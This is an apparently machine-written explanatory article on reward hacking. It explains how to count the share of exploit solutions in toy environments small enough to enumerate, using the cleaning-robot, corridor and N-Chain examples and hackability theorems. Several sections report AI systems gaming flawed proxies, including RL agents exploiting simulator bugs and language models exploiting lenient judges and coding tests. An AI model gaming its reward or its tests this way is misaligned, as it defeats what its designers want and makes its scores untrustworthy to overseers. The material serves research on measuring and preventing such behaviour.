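# Measuring the share of exploit solutions in toy environments small enough to enumerate

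## What an exploit fraction is and why one would measure it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule called a reward function returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to do more of whatever scored well. The designer has to write the reward function, but it is often hard to write down exactly what they want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but score the system on clicks or watch-time because well-being is difficult to measure. A program can then score very well while failing at what the designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a solution that does it is an exploit.

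The exploit fraction is the share of all possible solutions to a task that are exploits. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a system of practical size, because nobody can list all the solutions. In a toy environment, such as a grid of a dozen squares or a programming language limited to very short programs, one can list every solution and count the exploits.

### Eight ways to clean a house

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and it is deterministic if it always gives the same action for the same state. Here a deterministic policy consists of three yes-or-no choices, one per room, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies.

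Suppose the owner wants the whole house clean and values each room at one point. This is the true objective, which the designer of a toy environment writes as a second reward function and keeps out of training. But the owner asked only for the attic, so the robot's actual score comes from a proxy reward, which gives one point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A policy's return is the total it earns under a reward function, so every policy has a proxy return and a true return.

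Counting exploits requires a proxy threshold and a true threshold. If these are 1 and 3, the four of the eight policies that clean the attic meet the proxy threshold. One of them also cleans the other two rooms, and it is the only intended solution, meaning one that meets both thresholds. The other three (attic alone, attic and bedroom, attic and kitchen) are exploits because they meet the proxy threshold but miss the true one. The exploit fraction is therefore 3/8. The four policies that skip the attic are neither intended solutions nor exploits, including the one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, even though it leaves the house cleaner than the attic-only policy does.

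The thresholds are an addition to the original example. Skalse and colleagues asked whether the two rewards rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, which a single pair is enough to show. Measuring a fraction also requires choosing thresholds, and the choice affects the result. Lowering the true threshold from 3 to 2 reduces the fraction from 3/8 to 1/8, even though the robot and the house are the same. These exploits involve no cunning. The term covers a robot that cleans the attic and stops as well as one that tampers with its own scoring.

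*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) tests two hand-written policies in a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves. One policy conceals any dirt it stands on, and the other carries dirt to a bin. Both ran for 40 steps on each of 20 random layouts. The concealing policy averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0.0, while the binning policy averaged 23.9 and 3.6, so the proxy reward cannot distinguish a good cleaner from a useless one on that board. The experiment shows that both kinds of policy exist, but not how many of the other possible policies hide dirt and how many bin it. Many arguments in AI safety depend on questions of this kind.

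### Are exploits too rare for training to find?

The worry about extreme exploits predates most of the experiments. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, argued that the highest-scoring solution to a task tends to lie at a strange extreme of the solution space. For example, if a very capable system is scored on the number of smiling faces it produces, the highest-scoring plan makes the faces as small as possible to fit in more of them. This claim is about where the maximum is, so it could be true even if the maximum were one solution among 10⁶⁰.

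That rarity gives sceptics a reason to doubt that training would find an exploit. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's weights in small steps from their current values rather than searching the whole solution space for the best solution. In reinforcement learning, those steps also depend on behaviour that the system has actually produced. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) considers an agent that could press a button to trigger its own reinforcement. Pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, but an agent that has never been reinforced for such thoughts has no reason to start. Turner was disputing a fairly narrow claim, that trained agents will come to value the reward signal for its own sake, but the same reasoning applies to any exploit that an untrained system almost never stumbles on. If the exploit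 takes up a small enough share of the solution space, a training run of realistic length may never sample it.

A small exploit fraction cannot by itself keep training away from exploits, because intended solutions are rare too and training still finds them. Almost no setting of a network's weights plays decent chess, for example, but training finds such settings through a series of small improvements, where random search would take far too long.

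There is also direct evidence that training finds some odd policies. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across four simulated environments and trained agents on each. For five of the nine, the true reward dropped. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, while larger ones learned to leave it standing on the ramp, which kept traffic on the main road fast but delayed the car's passengers. In the Atari game Riverraid, some agents found a simulator bug that halted their plane at the start of the level, where nothing could destroy it. That looks like a rare policy, but the experiment cannot show whether it is, because Pan and colleagues trained agents and did not count policies.

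Counting can also mislead. *Counting arguments in ai safety* defines a counting argument as one that starts from a space with many more Xs than Ys and concludes that, without a strong reason to expect a Y, one will probably get an X. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes this inference using an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new data. Many such networks exist quite close to the good ones. They fit the training data almost perfectly but score below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training instead produced a network that scored 98.5%. Training can therefore miss bad solutions that are not especially hard to find, which makes it difficult to predict its results from how common or how rare those solutions are.

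One side argues that extreme exploits are a negligible share of what training could produce, and the other argues that the share doesn't matter. Nobody has measured the share for the systems they have in mind. In a toy environment, one can measure it by counting the exploits, then test whether it matters there by training many times and recording which solutions the runs reach.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

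"How common are exploits?" can mean at least three things. The exploit fraction is the share of all solutions that are exploits. The conditional exploit share is the share of exploits among solutions that meet the proxy threshold. The reach rate is the share of training runs that end in an exploit.

Simple arithmetic ties the two shares together:

exploit fraction = (share of solutions that meet the proxy threshold) × (conditional exploit share)

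The exploit fraction can therefore never exceed the conditional share, but it can be smaller by any factor. Neither constrains the reach rate. Here are three invented systems with a billion solutions each.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that meet the proxy threshold | 1,010 | 100 million | 990 million |
| Exploits among them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 million |
| Exploit fraction | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 98% |
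| Conditional exploit share | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Reach rate | 2% | 95% | 1% |

A and B have the same exploit fraction. In A, nearly every solution that scores well is an exploit, yet training usually ends in one of the ten intended solutions, perhaps because they lie close to where training starts. In B, exploits are rare both among all solutions and among those that score well, yet training almost always ends in an exploit, which could happen if each small step towards an exploit raised the score. In C, nearly every solution is an exploit, yet training does not end in one.

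The cleaning robot shows that the reach rate can change while the other two measures stay the same. Over the robot's eight policies, the exploit fraction is 3/8 and the conditional exploit share is 3/4. Suppose training changes one room at a time and keeps a change only if the proxy return goes up. A robot that starts by cleaning nothing will add the attic and stop, since no other room raises its proxy return. Every run then ends in an exploit, so the reach rate is 1. If the robot instead starts by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, adding the attic gives a clean house on every run, and the reach rate is 0.

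One kind of search, guess and check, does tie the reach rate to the count. The experimenter draws solutions at random until one meets the proxy threshold. If the draws follow the same weighting as the count, the chance of ending in an exploit equals the conditional exploit share. The conditional share is therefore usually the better number to compare with a training result, because a tiny exploit fraction may mean only that high-scoring solutions of every kind are rare.

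Belrose and Pope describe a case very like System A, in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. If we treat accuracy on the examples as the proxy and accuracy on unseen sums as the true objective, the exploit fraction is at most about one in 10⁴²⁶⁷, because only that proportion of all possible input-output tables gets the 992 examples right. Among those tables, the proportion with more than half the unseen sums correct is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, so the conditional exploit share is almost exactly 1. Yet trained networks do generalise to unseen sums. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting of this kind is unsound in general. A milder reading is that they should have counted weight settings instead of tables, since many settings can give the same table.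 The volume hypothesis (roughly, that training tends to find whatever kind of solution fills most of the weight space) builds on counting weight settings.

Studies of language models show the same gap between the share of exploits and whether training reaches them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, using a second language model's verdict as the only reward. Some of these judges accept certain empty or formulaic answers as correct. Before training, 19 of the small model's 174,760 sampled answers, about 1 in 9,200, matched any of the 14 such patterns the team tracked, and training runs from an unseeded start showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The arithmetic illustrates the sceptics' mechanism. With 256 answers per step, the judge would at first reward fewer than 0.03 such answers a step, or fewer than nine over a whole run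 at that rate. The patterns that took hold in other runs had each collected at least 234 rewarded answers beforehand.

Those other runs began from models that the team had fine-tuned to produce the patterns more often. Exploitation then set in in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and in no run on easy ones. The best predictor of which pattern came first was how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it: this product picked the right pattern in all 12 runs, and the judge's error rate alone in 6. So rarity did protect these models, up to a point, and the protection ended once the share rose and the problems were hard. (The 1 in 9,200 is a share of one model's answers. It is a relative of the exploit fraction, not a count over all policies.)

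A higher starting rate does not always lead to frequent hacking sooner, though. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks and noted when at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. Some models that began with a higher hacking rate took longer to reach that point. Results for the same starting model also changed considerably when the team altered the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts per problem, and they varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Factors other than the share therefore affect the reach rate.

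Published percentages need careful reading for the same reason. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, reports that one 3-billion-parameter model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family first needed fine-tuning on data that contained hacks, and then hacked in about 96% of its attempts at its peak. Because that figure describes a single trained model, it measures neither a reach rate, which would need many runs, nor how many possible policies are exploits. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such figures into one rate and recommends that reports state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit.

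### Listing the solutions, or sampling them

The cleanest way to get an exploit fraction is to enumerate every solution, compute its proxy and true returns, and count the exploits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains an environment small enough for this, with six states, three actions in each, and therefore 3⁶ = 729 deterministic policies. The experimenters made three proxies by adding a bonus to a few moves, and the best policy under each proxy came out at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentile of true return. These percentiles are exact because they rank each policy against all 729. However, each percentile gives the rank of one policy, not the share of exploits, and the experimenters chose the bonuses so that the best policy under each proxy would land in the bottom quarter.

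Checking every policy is practical only in very small environments, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of squares. With four moves available on every square, a 4-by-4 grid has 4¹⁶ deterministic policies, about 4.3 billion, and a computer that checks a million a second needs a little over an hour to check them all. A 5-by-5 grid would take the same computer about 36 years. A 10-by-10 grid, still a toy by ordinary standards, has around 10⁶⁰ policies.

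Past that point, and for neural networks with continuous weights, which can't be enumerated at all, the alternative is dense sampling. One draws many solutions at random, tests each against both thresholds, and takes the proportion of exploits as an estimate. Drawing at random requires a measure, which is a rule chosen in advance that assigns weight to solutions. The robot example gave each policy equal weight. For a network, one has to pick a distribution over the network's weights, and a different distribution can give a different fraction. Sampling is also inexact. If a million draws contain no exploits, one can conclude at 95% confidence only that the fraction is below about three in a million, which is no help if the exploits in dispute are one in 10²⁰.

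Perhaps for these reasons, exploit fractions have rarely been measured directly. Much of the evidence comes from studies that counted something related: policies with a poor true return, software patches that pass every test but leave the bug in place, or networks that fit their training data but generalise badly. These cases are easy to restate in terms of exploits by treating the tests or training data as the proxy and correct behaviour as the true objective. But a study that starts from patches that already pass the tests leaves out those that fail, so it lacks the denominator of the exploit fraction and can give at most a conditional exploit share.

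## Deciding which solutions count as exploits

An experimenter must test each solution against the same two thresholds, whether listing all the solutions or sampling them. Solutions that miss the proxy threshold are failures, whatever their true return, and form a third group alongside exploits and intended solutions.

Plain failures can therefore include some good behaviour, such as the robot skipping the attic and cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues consider such cases much less worrying than exploits, because a search for high proxy reward is unlikely to find them. They make an exception for simple behaviours, which might appear early in training and lead people to trust a proxy that later goes wrong.

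### Can the proxy be hacked at all?

The formal definition of hacking, which comes from Skalse and colleagues, needs no thresholds. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if no two policies in the set have one order under the first reward and the opposite order under the second. A tie under either reward never counts as a disagreement. Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it produces only ties, and two equivalent rewards put all the policies in the same order.

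Skalse and colleagues proved that no other unhackable pairs exist over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with set probabilities. The proof uses visit counts, meaning how often a policy takes each action in each state on average, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying the reward for each action in each state by its visit count and adding up the results gives the policy's return.

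1. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because the return is a weighted sum of those coordinates, all the points with the same return under one reward lie on a flat surface.
2. Take a policy that gives every action some probability. Any slight change to those probabilities gives another valid policy, so policies fill a small ball around the point.
3. Draw each reward's flat surface through the centre of the ball. If the surfaces cross, there is a wedge between them where the first return is higher than at the centre and the second is lower. The wedge contains policies, so the rewards are hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore share a surface, with both returns rising on the same side of it.
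4. All the flat surfaces for one reward are parallel, so two rewards that share a surface inside the ball agree everywhere. Any two policies that tie under one reward also tie under the other, and both rewards put all the policies in the same order. They are equivalent.

In the cleaning robot example, a little randomness is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable. Suppose the owner still wants three clean rooms but asks only for the attic and the bedroom, at one point each. Over the eight deterministic policies, this proxy is unhackable. A higher proxy return means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, so even if the kitchen is left dirty, the true return doesn't fall. This changes when policies can make random choices. Policy P always cleans the bedroom and kitchen and cleans the attic 99% of the time. Policy Q always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen. P has a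 proxy return of 1.99 and a true return of 2.99, while Q has 2 for both. Q therefore has a higher proxy return than P but a lower true return, which makes the pair hackable.

P is almost deterministic and almost optimal on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues showed that considering only such policies doesn't avoid hackability either, because the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies each contain a small ball.

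Finite sets of policies are different because they have gaps. Deterministic policies are separate points, so the wedge between two surfaces may contain none of them. To prove that a finite set allows a non-trivial unhackable pair that isn't equivalent, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into its exact opposite, avoiding trivial rewards on the way. At some point two policies must swap order, and they tie before they swap. The reward at the first such tie is unhackable because it hasn't reversed the order of any two policies, but it isn't equivalent to the original because two policies that used to differ now tie. In the robot example, each room can start at one point, with the kitchen's reward then gradually lowered. When that reward reaches zero, cleaning the attic alone ties with cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but no order has reversed. Below zero, the attic alone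 scores higher and the proxy is hackable.

This theorem needed a small correction. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that it fails when the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. This is always the case with two policies. A second reward either puts them in the same order (equivalent), reverses them (hackable) or ties them (trivial). A finite set avoids this problem if it has at least three policies whose visit counts do not lie on one line, which is easy to satisfy in practice.

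### Errors in a model of the environment

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also extend the definition to world models, which predict what an environment will do after each action. Some agents train or plan inside such a model, and the model can be wrong even if the reward is right. Two models are exploitable if one policy does better than another under the first model but worse under the second. Over all stochastic policies, any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable, just as with rewards. The guarantee for finite sets of policies does not carry over. They construct a two-state task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so all models of that task are equivalent.

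Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore relax the definition and count a reversal only if the gap between the two policies exceeds a margin ε under both models. They then calculate how far ahead an agent can look before a reversal of that size becomes possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 1, and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at any step, their formula gives an effective horizon of 11 steps. One can count exploits of this kind in a toy environment by treating the return inside the model as the proxy return and the return in the real environment as the true return.

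### From whether to how much

Almost every proxy can be hacked when the agent chooses actions probabilistically, as many reinforcement learning agents do. For deterministic policies, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer may well have written a different one. A test that nearly every proxy fails is little help in comparing proxies. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and they note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Measuring how much of the solution space consists of exploits is more useful.

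They suggest grading the answer by counting the pairs of policies that the proxy puts in the wrong order. This can give a very different impression from the exploit fraction. The robot's eight policies form 28 pairs, and the attic-only proxy reverses just one of them (attic alone against bedroom and kitchen), although its exploit fraction was 3/8. The proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom reverses no pairs. Yet with a proxy threshold of 2 and a true threshold of 3, cleaning only those two rooms is an exploit, so the exploit fraction is 1/8. An unhackable proxy can still have exploits because two policies that tie on the proxy may differ in ways the owner cares about.

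### How bad is bad enough?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say in *Correlated Proxies* that there is little existing literature on how low a policy's true return must be to count as reward hacking. They argue that a definition needs such a threshold, because people would readily call it reward hacking if a language model learned to produce high-scoring nonsense, but not necessarily if its answers were only mediocre. They set the threshold at the true return of a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. If training on the proxy gives something worse, the designer would have done better to keep the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

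One of their test environments is a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy had a true reward of 5.86. Training on the proxy alone gave a median of 2.35 over five runs, which is below the threshold. Training on the true reward gave 8.54. A method that kept the robot's choice of actions close to the base policy's reached 6.24, which passes but would fail if the threshold were 90% of 8.54, or about 7.7.

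*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares several reference points for an agent's performance. A policy can fall short of the best possible return, which theoretical work often uses as the reference point, and still do good. The worst possible return is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, but the usual worry is about agents that cause harm while pursuing something else. The paper therefore proposes the return with no agent deployed as the line between helpful and harmful. A robot that accidentally knocks over a vase can still fall below that line, so the paper adds a much lower reference point, called orthogonal value, which is the expected return of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance has fallen from the no-agent return towards orthogonal value. In the paper's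 example gridworld, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so performance halfway between them would be about 3.9. The definition averages over the designer's uncertainty, so it would need some adapting to serve as a threshold for single policies.

An experimenter should choose among these reference points based on the claim they want to make. Counting policies below the optimum measures how often a high proxy score comes with a missed opportunity, while counting policies below the no-agent return measures how often it comes with harm.

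None of these thresholds can distinguish accidents from exploits. The vase-breaking robot might have earned its proxy return by doing the task as intended and broken the vase by accident, but that can't be determined from the two returns. To exclude accidents, the experimenter can recompute the proxy return without the flawed part of the reward, such as the sprinkler bonus. A policy that still meets the proxy threshold did not depend on the flaw. In an environment with chance events, a good policy can also have one bad episode, so the test should use average returns.

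The proxy also has to be plausible. If it is just the true reward with the sign flipped, most high-scoring policies will be exploits, but we learn nothing from the count about proxies that anyone would choose. Laidlaw and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

### Beating the intended solution or only matching it

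With the attic-only proxy, all four policies that clean the attic score 1. The robot therefore has no exploits if an exploit must beat the intended solution on the proxy, but three if it only has to match it. Matching is usually the better rule, because nothing in the proxy would lead training to favour the policy that cleans the whole house over the other three.

Bad solutions with lower proxy scores can matter too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers policy gradient training, which makes actions more likely when they have scored well. A bad output that scores above the best output on the proxy can lead to reward hacking. One that scores below the best output but above the system's initial average can slow training by keeping the system near it for a while. An experimenter might set the proxy threshold at the intended solution's score to study where training ends, or lower to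 study where it stalls. When the proxy is a set of software tests, the usual threshold is passing all of them.

Returns in a toy environment often take only a few values, so many solutions can land exactly on a threshold, and changing "at least" to "more than" moves all of them from one side of it to the other. Rounding errors can also push solutions across a threshold, which is a good reason to use whole-number rewards.

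### Reporting the whole curve

An experimenter who has enumerated the solutions already has both returns for each one, so recounting at other thresholds takes almost no extra computation. They should report the exploit fraction as a curve over the thresholds and mark the pair of thresholds they chose before counting. Here is an invented environment with 1,000 policies, sorted by their returns.

| | True return 0 | True return 4 | True return 7 | True return 10 |
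|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy return 5 | 700 | 150 | 40 | 10 |
| Proxy return 8 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Proxy return 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 | 2 |

Exactly 100 policies qualify at a proxy threshold of 8, and 30 qualify at a threshold of 10. The next table gives the number of exploits among the qualifying policies at each threshold, with the conditional exploit share in brackets.

| True threshold | Proxy threshold 8 | Proxy threshold 10 |
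|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 (16%) | 6 (20%) |
| 7 | 49 (49%) | 9 (30%) |
| 10 | 93 (93%) | 28 (93%) |

With the proxy threshold at 8, moving the true threshold from 4 to 10 raises the exploit fraction from 1.6% to 9.3%. Raising the true threshold can never lower this fraction, and raising the proxy threshold can never increase it. The conditional share, which is the fraction of high scorers that are exploits, can move either way. Raising the proxy threshold from 8 to 10 increases it from 16% to 20% if the true threshold is 4, but cuts it from 49% to 30% if the true threshold is 7. Someone who reported results for only one true threshold could therefore conclude from the same thousand policies that a higher proxy threshold makes high scorers more likely to be exploits, or less likely, depending on the true threshold they chose.

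If the proxy threshold drops to 5, every policy meets it, so the exploit fraction is the share of all policies with a poor true return. That share is 71.6% when the true threshold is 4.

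## Counting every policy in a small gridworld

### A corridor with sixteen policies

A small example is a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with a goal just beyond cell 3. An agent starts in cell 1 and can move left or right. Moving left in cell 0 leaves it where it is. The episode ends at the goal or after 12 steps. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal, so the true reward is 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The proxy reward is 3 for reaching the goal, plus 1 each time the agent enters cell 2, to encourage progress.

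A deterministic policy chooses one of two actions in each of four cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. A program can list them by counting from 0 to 15 in binary and reading each digit as the action in one cell. It runs each policy, adds up both rewards, and stores the pair of returns. One run per policy is enough because the corridor is deterministic.

| Choices that matter | What the agent does | Policies | Proxy return | True return |
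|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in cell 1 | Stays in cells 0 and 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in 1, left in 2 | Shuttles between 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Right in 1 and 2, left in 3 | Shuttles between 2 and 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Right in 1, 2 and 3 | Reaches the goal in three steps | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The shuttling policies enter cell 2 on every odd-numbered step, so they collect a proxy reward of 6 in 12 steps. The proxy threshold is 4, the score of a policy that does what the designer wanted, and the true threshold is 1. With these thresholds, six policies are exploits, two are intended solutions and eight are plain failures. The exploit fraction is 6/16 and the conditional exploit share is 6/8.

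These figures depend on the episode length. A loop through cell 2 earns 1 every two steps until the episode ends, while the route to the goal earns 4 and stops. If the episode lasts six steps or fewer, no loop earns more than 3, so the corridor has no exploits at this threshold. At seven or eight steps the loops tie with the goal, and from nine steps on they beat it. An experimenter therefore has to report the episode length along with the thresholds.

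### What the count costs

A gridworld with |S| states and the same |A| actions in each state has |A|^|S| deterministic policies. With four actions, that is 262,144 policies for 9 cells and about 10¹⁵ for 25. If the number of actions varies by cell, the total is the product of the number of actions in each cell.

The exponent is the number of states, which can be far larger than the number of cells. The 5-by-5 board in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* has four patches of dirt, each of which can be exposed, covered or gone, and the agent may or may not be carrying dirt. That gives 25 × 3⁴ × 2 = 4,050 combinations. A few hundred of these cannot occur, because the agent can't carry dirt while all four patches are still in place. With six actions available in each remaining state, there are more than 10²⁸⁰⁰ policies. An environment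 in which the agent's position is the whole state is a better starting point for an exact count.

Listing the states is usually much easier than listing the policies. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) listed the states of 155 popular reinforcement learning benchmarks. With a full table of states and moves, a program can compute the exact return of any one policy, even if actions sometimes have random effects, as they do in the 729-policy environments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. That paper started with all the probability on the first state and pushed it forward one step at a time under a given policy, which gives the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying these counts by the proxy rewards gives the proxy return. The same counts can be used with the true rewards, so computing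 the true return as well takes almost no extra computation.

In a deterministic world there is a much bigger saving. Goenka, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs*, point out that a policy followed from a given start traces a single path that eventually runs into a loop, and that this path and loop completely determine its return. What the policy would do in cells it never visits makes no difference. A trajectory that acts in k cells therefore stands for every policy that makes the same k choices, and there are

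|A|^(|S| − k)

of those. Instead of listing policies, a program can follow the agent from the start and branch only when it comes to a new cell. It ends a branch at the goal, at the time limit, or at a cell where the agent has already been on that branch, because from there the behaviour repeats.

The corridor has five such trajectories. Three of them act in two cells (bumping against the left end, shuttling between 0 and 1, and shuttling between 1 and 2), so each stands for 2² = 4 policies. The other two act in three cells, so each stands for 2 policies. The weights add up to 16, which equals |A|^|S|, and checking this total is a good test of the program.

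Counting routes instead of policies saves a great deal of work on larger boards. A 5-by-5 grid has 10¹⁵ policies, but only 8,512 routes lead from one corner to the opposite corner without revisiting a cell. The program also has to follow the routes that end in loops, but an ordinary computer can do that quickly. The saving mostly disappears if moves sometimes go wrong at random, because one policy can then lead the agent through almost any cell.

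### Bad-policy density

Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Bad-Policy Density*, counted policies for a different purpose. They wanted a measure of how hard an environment is to learn, and proposed the fraction of deterministic policies that do badly in it. For a threshold τ,

BPD(τ) = (number of policies π with V^π(s₀) ≤ τ) / |A|^|S|

where V^π(s₀) is the expected return of policy π from the starting state s₀, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 for every environment and can only rise as τ rises.

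The main example is the N-Chain, a row of N cells with the start at the left end. Moving right from the last cell earns 1. Elsewhere, each move earns a fixed reward that depends on its direction. In the harder variant, moving left earns 0.05 and moving right earns −0.2, so an agent that looks only one step ahead goes the wrong way. In the easier variant, moving left earns 0.5 and moving right earns 0.

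A chain of three cells is small enough to work out by hand, using their discount of 5% per step and assuming that a left move in the first cell leaves the agent there. Going right all the way is worth about 18 in both variants. Staying at the left end, which half of the eight policies do, is worth 1 in the harder variant and 10 in the easier one. With τ at 9, the bad-policy density is 7/8 in the harder chain and 3/8 in the easier one, although both have the same cells, moves and best policy. Abel and colleagues evaluated every policy exactly for chains of several lengths and found the same pattern, with density rising steeply with τ in the harder variant and gradually in the easier one. Lengthening the chain also raised the density, mostly over the first few cells.

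Bad-policy density requires checking one return per policy, but the exploit fraction requires checking two, so the program has to keep each policy's true and proxy returns together. Counting separately for each reward isn't always enough. In the corridor, 14 of the 16 policies have a true return of 0, and 8 of the 16 miss the proxy threshold. Subtracting gives the correct exploit fraction, 6/16, only because every policy that reaches the goal also meets the proxy threshold. From the two totals alone, one could conclude only that the fraction lies between 6/16 and 8/16.

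Gridworlds with two returns are already a standard tool. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of environments, none larger than 10 by 10, in which the agent receives a visible reward while the experimenter judges it by a hidden performance function. That function measures both task completion and safety, so an agent that does nothing can score below one that finishes the task unsafely. If the threshold on the true return is set just above the score for doing nothing, some unsafe policies could therefore be counted as intended solutions.

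Abel and colleagues list several weaknesses of their measure, all of which also apply to the exploit fraction. The choice of τ may be arbitrary, so they suggest plotting the whole curve, and an environment with infinitely many states or actions needs a measure over policies instead of a count. The measure also covers only one starting state. If the corridor's agent starts in cell 3, the goal is one move away and half of the policies reach it, for a proxy return of 3. With the proxy threshold lowered to 3, six of the 16 policies are still exploits, but the conditional exploit share drops from 75% to 43% (6 of 14).

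Leaving out policies that choose at random can make a large difference. Only 2 of the 16 deterministic policies reach the goal from cell 1, yet an agent that chooses each action by coin toss gets there within 12 steps in 48% of episodes. Its random choices let it leave loops that would trap a deterministic policy.

The density's most important weakness for predicting training is that it does not measure how rewards guide learning. Two reward functions can have the same density even if one rewards every step in the right direction and the other gives reward only at the end. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* gives some evidence that such guidance is common. In about two-thirds of its 155 benchmarks, an agent could act optimally just by choosing, in each state, the action that would lead to the highest return if all its later actions were random.

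### Why no formula gives the count

Counting the best policies is easy. Let V\*(s) be the highest return achievable from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Standard methods compute both quickly. Abel and colleagues then count the actions that tie for best in each state and multiply:

number of optimal policies = ∏ₛ (number of actions a with Q\*(s, a) = V\*(s))

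The result covers only policies that would act optimally from every state. If the corridor has no time limit and the proxy has a 5% discount per step, looping through cell 2 is best. The best action is right in cells 0 and 1 and left in cell 3, while the two actions tie in cell 2, so the formula gives 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. But all six looping policies earn the same proxy return from cell 1. The formula leaves out four of them because each would take a suboptimal action in a cell it never visits.

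No such product gives the count below the optimum, because a good action in one state can make up for a poor action in another. Abel and colleagues prove that this makes the count hard. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target.

1. Give the environment one state per number. In each, one action earns the number and the other earns nothing, and either action ends the episode.
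2. Let the first move send the agent to one of these states at random, with equal chances. A policy's expected return is then the sum of the numbers it would take, divided by how many numbers are on the list. Every subset of the list corresponds to some policy.
3. Compute the bad-policy density with τ just above the return for the target sum, and again with τ just below it. The difference is the share of subsets that hit the target exactly.

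With the list 3, 5, 8 and a target of 8, five of the eight subsets have a sum of at most 8 and three have a sum below 8. The other two, 8 alone and 3 with 5, hit the target. A fast way to compute the density could solve any subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are all equally hard, and nobody has found a method for any of them that stays fast as the problem grows. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and computer scientists call counting problems of this difficulty #P-hard.

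Counting policies can be hard even without the random first move. If the same states are arranged in a fully deterministic corridor, where the agent passes through all of them and takes or leaves each number, the returns are the subset sums themselves. Branching on trajectories wouldn't help there, because every trajectory visits every cell.

Even deciding whether an exploit exists can be hard. With a single return, one can compute the best policy and check whether it meets the threshold. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that with two returns, it is NP-complete to decide whether any deterministic policy meets a threshold on each. Their thresholds can be lower or upper limits, so this covers the search for a policy with a proxy return of at least p and a true return of at most t. They also found that the problem can often be solved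 in practice. They translated it into an integer program, a standard form of optimisation problem for which good software exists, and handled models with tens of thousands of states, many with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies. That software could find an exploit in an environment much too large to enumerate, but it would not count the others.

### What a random sample misses

If listing and branching both take too long, we can estimate the fraction by sampling policies at random. Abel and colleagues show that this gives good additive accuracy, meaning the estimate is likely to fall within a chosen distance of the true fraction. With 500 draws, that distance is at most about 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many policies there are.

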